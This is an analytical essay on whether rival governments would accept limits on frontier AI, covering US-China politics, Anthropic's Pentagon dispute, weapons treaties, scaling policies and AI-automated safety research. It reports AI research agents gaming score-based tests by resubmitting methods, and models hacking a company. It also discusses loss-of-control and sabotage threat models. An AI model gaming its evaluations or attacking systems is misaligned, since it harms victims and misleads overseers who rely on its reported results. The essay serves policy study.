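On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI companies should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the American edge would threaten national security.

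If the United States slowed down alone, China would probably catch up, perhaps within months. But Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, was calling for the two countries to slow down together. Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. That is plausible if the main danger is what China would do with powerful AI, but much less so if it is that developers lose control of their own systems, because the winner could lose control too.

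The Trump administration also objects to international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the talks with China must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could stifle the technology. A better substitute wouldn't answer this objection, just as cheap clean fuel wouldn't answer it in the shipping talks.

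Xi sounded more willing to accept limits. At the White House he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. But he did not propose a cap on training, and a country can promise human control while it builds more powerful models. Because China trails the United States, it would also gain from a slowdown that kept the gap from widening. Xi's remarks are therefore weak evidence of what China would give up.

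China objects mainly to American limits on chip exports. Loosening them was one of Xi's top requests in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). In July China had launched an organisation for cooperation on AI with 29 countries, including Pakistan, whose foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In Asia Times, Chinese commentators predicted that Washington would tighten its controls further and that this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Beijing could see an American offer of safe but less capable AI as another attempt to keep China behind.

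At the same Security Council meeting, Clément Delangue described how a safer model can fail someone under attack. In the summer, OpenAI's models hacked his company, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. When its staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Military planners could also conclude that a safeguard that rarely interferes with ordinary work may get in the way during a fight.

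### Why the Pentagon rejected a restricted model

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers and prohibited only two uses of its frontier model, Claude: "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

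Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared that Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The decision also restricted contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

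Claude with these restrictions nearly met the definition of a substitute. The department could have kept using it for jobs such as programming and analysis, and there is no sign that the price was a problem. The department refused because it wanted to decide for itself how to use the model, within the law. This is direct evidence that a government may reject a capable AI system over restrictions on a few uses, even when the system would do most of the work the government wants done.

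Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. The court considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the risk.

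On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case concerns whether the government acted lawfully, so the outcome won't show whether armed forces can manage without autonomous weapons.

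Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon doesn't show what the department would accept if its rivals faced the same restrictions. Accepting Anthropic's terms would have restricted the Pentagon without stopping the Chinese or Russian armed forces from using other models for the same purposes.

The Pentagon may also have objected to a supplier setting the rules. A government negotiates a treaty and can interpret it for itself, whereas these terms came from a company that might refuse to help, or change its model, during a conflict. European governments worry about renting American computing power for similar reasons. A government can also be strict about terms when it can buy something similar elsewhere, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. It had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July.

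Nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum, the same administration announced the understanding with Xi on human involvement in military decisions. The understanding requires much less than Anthropic did, so it is less of a reversal than it looks. Bessent spoke of having a human involved in launching a major operation. Under that rule, drones could choose and kill their own targets once a general had approved the operation. Anthropic's terms were meant to prevent Claude from being used for that kind of warfare. The administration may have found the understanding acceptable because it was narrower, because no company would enforce it, or because it also covered China. The two episodes differ in all three ways, so we can't tell from them which mattered most.

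### Negotiating rules for autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons are a closer test, because the rules would apply to rival armed forces too. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process for reaching a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

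Instead of an autonomous drone, armed forces can already use a similar drone with a person who approves each attack. How well this substitute works depends on the enemy. Jamming can cut the link to the operator, and even a few seconds' delay may be fatal against a weapon that needs no approval. If both sides need human approval, the delay matters much less because both sides face it. The supervised drone is therefore a better substitute when both sides keep a treaty than when one country restrains itself alone.

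The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which counts against the view that governments will give up a weapon as long as their rivals do too. Each government may want to keep these weapons even if its rivals give them up, or it may expect the other to cheat. An inspector might be unable to tell a supervised drone from an autonomous one, since the difference can be a few lines of software that an army could change overnight. In the joining condition, the pL term is the expected loss from such undetected cheating.

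The Geneva decision commits governments to negotiate but gives little indication of what they will accept. The conference normally works by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block a binding text in two years. Smaller countries could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did with landmines, but it would not bind the armed forces they fear most. Finland left the landmine treaty partly because Russia had never joined it.

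### When being ahead matters more than the cost

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that competition makes voluntary restraint very unlikely. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang headed the AI company Scale AI at the time. They object to a proposal for countries to pause once AI shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, because armed forces want those very abilities.

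For some military purposes, what makes a model dangerous to others is also what makes it useful, so no safe version can provide most of the benefit. A hospital that uses AI to read scans loses nothing if the model can't break into foreign computer networks, but a military cyber command would lose the capability it was paying for.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect deterrence, rather than restraint, to hold back the most dangerous projects. Suppose one country tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate all the others. Its rivals have reason to stop the project, because success would put them at that country's mercy and a loss of control could harm everyone. So they would spy on the project, then sabotage it with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Expecting this, no country would openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement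 "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes the situation among the leading AI powers.

If that is right, a limit on AI could hold without any substitute, because states that broke it would risk sabotage. But rivals would have to notice a dangerous project in time, which is hard because training runs look much alike from outside. They would also have to agree roughly on what counts as a bid for dominance. That is harder than recognising a nuclear attack, since a new AI model might be a commercial product, a weapon or both. A threat to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons may also not be believable. Better inspections would make this kind of deterrence more stable, so it needs some of the same inspection arrangements as a treaty.

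The political scientist Joseph Grieco suggested in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state worries about how much its partner gains from an agreement, because a partner that grows stronger may one day become an enemy. In a version of his formula, an agreement that gives a state x and its rival y is worth x − k(y − x) to that state, where k measures how much the state minds falling behind. If k = 0, the state cares only about its own gain.

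In an example with invented numbers, each of two states gains 2 for every state that shows restraint. A state that shows restraint also loses 3, or 1 if it has a good substitute. The results for one of the states are below.

| Agreement | Its own gain (x) | Rival's gain (y) | Worth if k = 0 | Worth if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It restrains itself alone, without a substitute | −1 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
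| It restrains itself alone, with a substitute | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both restrain themselves, and neither has a substitute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both restrain themselves, but only the rival has a substitute | 1 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

A state that cares only about its own gain would limit its AI unilaterally once it had the substitute. A highly competitive state still wouldn't, because its rival would gain more. But it would accept an equal limit on both sides even without a substitute, since neither would fall behind. In the last row, only the rival has a substitute, so the competitive state would reject the treaty even though it would still gain 1.

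A safe alternative would help a treaty between rivals more if both could use it equally well. If an American company developed a safe system and the US government restricted its export, China would have a new reason to refuse a limit. Sharing the system would remove that reason, but many American politicians would object to giving a rival valuable technology.

### Limits that bind both sides

Rivals have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they valued highly, because the limits also applied to their main competitors. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep their battleship fleets in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. They scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. No navy had a cheap replacement for a battleship, but each needed fewer of them if the others had fewer too, and all of them saved money. Inspectors were hardly necessary, because battleships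 took years to build and were hard to hide during construction.

The treaty also shows how such a bargain can fail. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number, so the three navies competed in cruisers instead. It also preserved the navies' relative positions, which suited the two leading countries better than Japan. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936.

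An AI treaty would face the same difficulty. If it froze development, with the United States and China keeping their existing models but training no stronger ones, the United States would keep its lead, which is what Trump says he wants. China would be in Japan's position, with a treaty that made it permanently second. If the treaty instead set a ceiling above China's best models, Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear. MIRI's draft is closer to a freeze than to such a ceiling.

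Negotiators could try to compensate whichever country did worse. Under a freeze, the United States could offer China the chips that Xi has asked for, or access to American models for medicine and industry. But more chips would make it easier for China to train a forbidden model quickly if the treaty collapsed. The United States would therefore probably want to keep the chips in monitored data centres, which China might not accept.

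Safe alternatives could make this bargain easier by meeting civilian needs. If guarded models and narrow tools could satisfy hospitals, factories and most office workers, fewer people in either country would have an economic reason to oppose a limit, and the remaining dispute would mostly concern military power. But rivals would also compare how quickly each could return to the forbidden technology. If one country could turn its safe system into a military one in a week and the other needed a year, the slower country would be exposed even while both kept the treaty.

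## Can limits come first and draw the substitutes after them?

Rival governments might accept a limit that binds them both, even with no safe alternative to the AI they give up. The two main arguments for starting with the limit are that superintelligence is so dangerous that nobody needs a replacement for it, and that companies will develop safer technology only once they expect a limit. AI companies' own rules offer some support for the second argument. Those rules led to working safeguards where engineers had a good idea of what to build, but not where the task looked impossible.

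### If building it would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to race and would want a treaty out of fear for its own survival. Such a government would lose nothing by giving up superintelligence, so it wouldn't ask for a substitute.

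Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a government might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence if its leaders thought it had a 95% chance of bringing them wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidence points to near-certain death, but many experts disagree. Scher and colleagues say many experts estimate the risk at around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most of the researchers gave a lower figure.

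Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance should be enough to make governments stop. Whether it is depends on what a government thinks it would gain. Suppose it values a successful superintelligence at 10 and counts extinction as a loss of 100. A joint limit would remove both possibilities, and a good substitute would provide 6 of the 10 safely. (These numbers are invented.)

| Chance of extinction | Expected value of building | Would it accept a limit with no substitute (worth 0)? | Would it accept a limit with a substitute (worth 6)? |
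|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | No | No |
| 5% | 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 10% | −1 | Yes | Yes |

Without a substitute, this government accepts the limit only if it puts the chance of extinction above about 9%, but a substitute lowers that threshold to a little under 4%. A substitute therefore matters most to governments that think the danger is real but unlikely. If the government counted extinction as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a 1% chance would be enough for it to accept the limit without any substitute.

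The table compares only building superintelligence now with never building it. A limit could instead postpone it. Suppose that waiting reduced the eventual benefit from 10 to 8, but safety research in the meantime cut the risk from 5% to 1%. Waiting would then be worth 6.9 and building now 4.5, so even the less worried government should wait. But it would have to believe that the research would succeed and that its rivals would wait too.

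Yudkowsky and Soares rely on enforcement for governments that remain unconvinced. A coalition of major powers would say that it regards any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its members' lives, and would use military force as a last resort. This threat might deter a small country, but it is much less convincing against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and the coalition would need them as members.

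### Did companies' own limits lead to safeguards?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described dangerous abilities that future models might have and the safeguards the company would need before using such models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic adopted this voluntary limit before it had all the safeguards that would let it release more dangerous models, so the limit came before its substitute.

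One threshold concerned models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The required safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included better protection against jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, because it expected later models might. Anthropic switched them on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before determining whether the model needed them, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*.

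Holden Karnofsky, who led a later revision of the policy at Anthropic, thinks the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy. The policy also helped coordinate people across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with complaints about blocked requests and worked with the firms that host Anthropic's models. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal gave managers a reason to insist on this work.

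Anthropic (2026) also credits the policy with stronger safeguards at reasonable cost. But Anthropic and Karnofsky both have an interest in the policy looking successful, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and some companies built similar classifiers. They may have been following Anthropic, or they may all have been responding to models becoming more capable in biology. Dugoua compared research on CFC substitutes with research on unrelated chemicals, but nobody has done a comparable study of AI safeguards.

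What the security team worked on is better evidence that the policy had an effect. Karnofsky thinks the policy drew the team towards protecting model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems, and worries that more ordinary security work suffered. A team that was only trying to improve security would probably have spread its effort more widely. This suggests that the policy changed what people worked on, but not that they did more safety work overall.

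The higher thresholds worked badly. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that models would cross them within two years. People understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers by then, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make gradual improvements and hope for more time. Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the thresholds, because concluding otherwise would mean a costly pause.

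In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these commitments with a roadmap of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It also published stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. The company had already loosened an earlier promise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical 2025 post, notes that the company promised in 2023 to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but had not publicly done so when it released Claude Opus 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

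Karnofsky concludes that a target drives progress when it is ambitious but achievable. The ozone treaty fits that description, because chemists already had candidate substitutes when governments signed it. The policy's failure at higher levels is weaker evidence about treaties, because Karnofsky opposed a pause partly on the grounds that competitors would have carried on, and a treaty would be meant to stop them too.

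### Linking a limit to its substitutes

A treaty can start with modest measures and schedule reviews to tighten them. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building because governments aren't ready for the full limits they propose. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against smaller first steps because they believe the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late.

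AI limits would need frequent review. The ozone treaty's members took almost three years to turn a cut into a ban, and better algorithms could leave a training cap badly out of date in that time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal for members to reconsider the training threshold at least once a year, and another for a review every couple of months.

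Exemptions would allow important uses to continue. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares allows exceptions like those in MIRI's draft if two-thirds of a 15-member council agree and the agency's director considers the activity safe. Unlike the methyl bromide exemptions, these wouldn't require an applicant to show that no alternative existed. The methyl bromide requirement at least gave the other members a reason to ask each year whether an alternative had appeared.

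A treaty could also make a ban depend on an official finding. The American ban on exporting bomb-grade uranium for medical isotopes began only after two cabinet secretaries certified that the substitute was sufficient. An AI version might ban a type of frontier model for hospital use once a narrower system could do the work. Scholefield and colleagues instead propose that public AI safety institutes examine models above a compute threshold, and that governments be required to pause any model the institutes consider an unacceptable risk. They also describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues to prohibit the most dangerous AI until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

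When the evidence is unclear, which may be most of the time, a pause that requires proof of danger may never start, and a ban that lasts until someone proves safety may never end. Anthropic, for example, found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but by the time such a study finishes, companies have released more powerful models.

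### Finke's conditions for raising the cap

Finke examined how an agreement to limit AI might end. He assumed that the NATO countries and China had signed a cap on training compute, which they could raise in steps. He looked at existing treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none specified an achievement that would end the treaty. Most set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

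Finke compared seven approaches using four criteria. He ranked accuracy first, meaning how well a condition reflects whether the risk has really fallen. Second was how much freedom the condition leaves each government. Third was verifiability, or how clearly everyone can see that the condition has been met, and fourth was whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Approach | Accuracy | Governments' freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
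|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition for raising the cap | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Members may leave after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

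"Preparedness" covers research on AI safety and on society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only approach that Finke graded high on accuracy. It would also give companies the best reason to develop substitutes, because a safer system could help reopen a profitable market. The same incentive would encourage them to pass the test with an unsafe system.

Other conditions could be manipulated in different ways. Someone who wanted the cap to stay could deliberately cause an AI incident. If the condition were a global AI project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing to join. Under a fixed time limit, developers who expected the cap to expire could spend the final years preparing to race.

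Finke recommends combining several of the approaches. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. After an extraordinary event, a member could leave on four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice.

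Five years would give governments time to learn what a good condition looks like, and the cap would already be in force. But the recommendation doesn't answer the question Finke considers most important, since he couldn't judge the accuracy of conditions nobody has written. The recommendation also favours members who want the cap to end. An extension needs agreement, so a government could block every proposed condition, refuse to extend and begin training when the five years ran out. Letting the cap continue unless members agreed to raise it would prevent this, although fewer governments might then sign.

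### A sample clause and how to cheat it

A clause that combined an exemption with a search for substitutes might read:

> No member may train an AI model above the ceiling. Members may exempt a named civilian use for two years if no permitted system can do 80% of the work at up to twice the cost. A panel that the other members choose will run the tests. The exemption ends when a permitted system passes. Until then, the exempted member must pay a tenth of its project's cost towards developing one.

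Like the Schumer Amendment on reactor fuel, this clause requires work on a replacement and doesn't leave the judgment to the user. But suppose a government wants a bigger general-purpose model and applies for an exemption for drug discovery. The panel lists 100 tasks, and a permitted system completes 85, so the application should fail. The government then persuades the panel to add ten tasks that only a frontier model could do, such as running a whole research programme without human scientists. The permitted system's score falls to 85 out of 110, or 77%, and the government gets its exemption.

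A government seeking a military advantage could argue that drug discovery draws on many subjects and train its exempted model on almost everything. When the exemption ended two years later, the government would still have a powerful general model. It would gladly pay the levy, which would have added 10% to the cost.

The panel could make this harder by fixing the task list before anyone applied and restricting the training data to relevant subjects. Inspectors could keep the weights in a monitored data centre and delete them when the exemption ended, though they would struggle to prove that nobody had made a copy. A company selling the permitted system could also cheat by training it on the test tasks, so that it passed without being much use to chemists, so the panel would need to keep some tasks secret.

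### Using AI to develop safer AI

AI systems could shorten the wait for substitutes by doing some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. They saw the scores, shared results and repeated the process for up to two days.

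The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, so the safety tax on those abilities was small. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

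In a more ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on a test of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. A company might therefore be able to make a new model safer quickly and cheaply, at least in ways it already knows how to measure.

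The agents needed a score to optimise, and the most worrying failures may not have one. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no tests, and that some may appear only when a model works by itself for days. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. A treaty that raised the cap once models passed a published list of safety tests would reward companies for optimising test scores, and they might meet the condition long before their models were safe.

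AI did less well at judging which research was worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. People may have to choose the direction of safety research for some time, even if AI runs most of the experiments.

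Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI-produced safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then believe an unsafe model was safe, and under a treaty that mistake could lead governments to raise the cap for everyone. A slow search that finds no substitute would at least leave the cap in place.

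A limit on AI could also obstruct the search for substitutes. The draft treaty by Yudkowsky and Soares restricts research into more capable or efficient training methods and into kinds of AI other than machine learning. An agency would decide which research to ban and which to monitor. A new design such as LawZero's predictor could fall under these rules if it performed well enough to replace a frontier model.

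But the limit would still allow experiments like those of Chen and colleagues. Half an hour on one of their chips uses at most about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. The agents also ran on existing models, which people could keep using. Scher and colleagues doubt that such models can solve the harder safety problems of superintelligence, and more capable models would be more dangerous to use. Governments can test how much safety research existing models can do before deciding whether it needs more capable ones.

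### Waiting for a perfect substitute

Someone can always find a task that a substitute does badly, so a government that insists on a perfect one may never accept a limit. The United States still has not joined the landmine treaty, nearly three decades after Clinton made signing it depend on finding replacements for the mines. Delay could be more damaging with AI than with landmines. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread and become harder to track, and that governments may build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive inspections.

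Supporters of substitutes can reply that a limit with no substitute may not last. Anthropic abandoned its strictest commitments about two and a half years after first publishing the policy, before it had to act on them. A government under a training cap would face growing pressure as better chips and algorithms made the forbidden models cheaper to build. If it left the agreement with a large stock of chips, it might also advance faster than it would have without a cap, and lose some of the time gained for safety research.

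Even so, a temporary limit could be worth having. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. Its value would depend on how governments used the time. They would need to fund safer systems from the start and control chip stocks, so that a government tempted to leave had something useful to keep and couldn't race ahead immediately.
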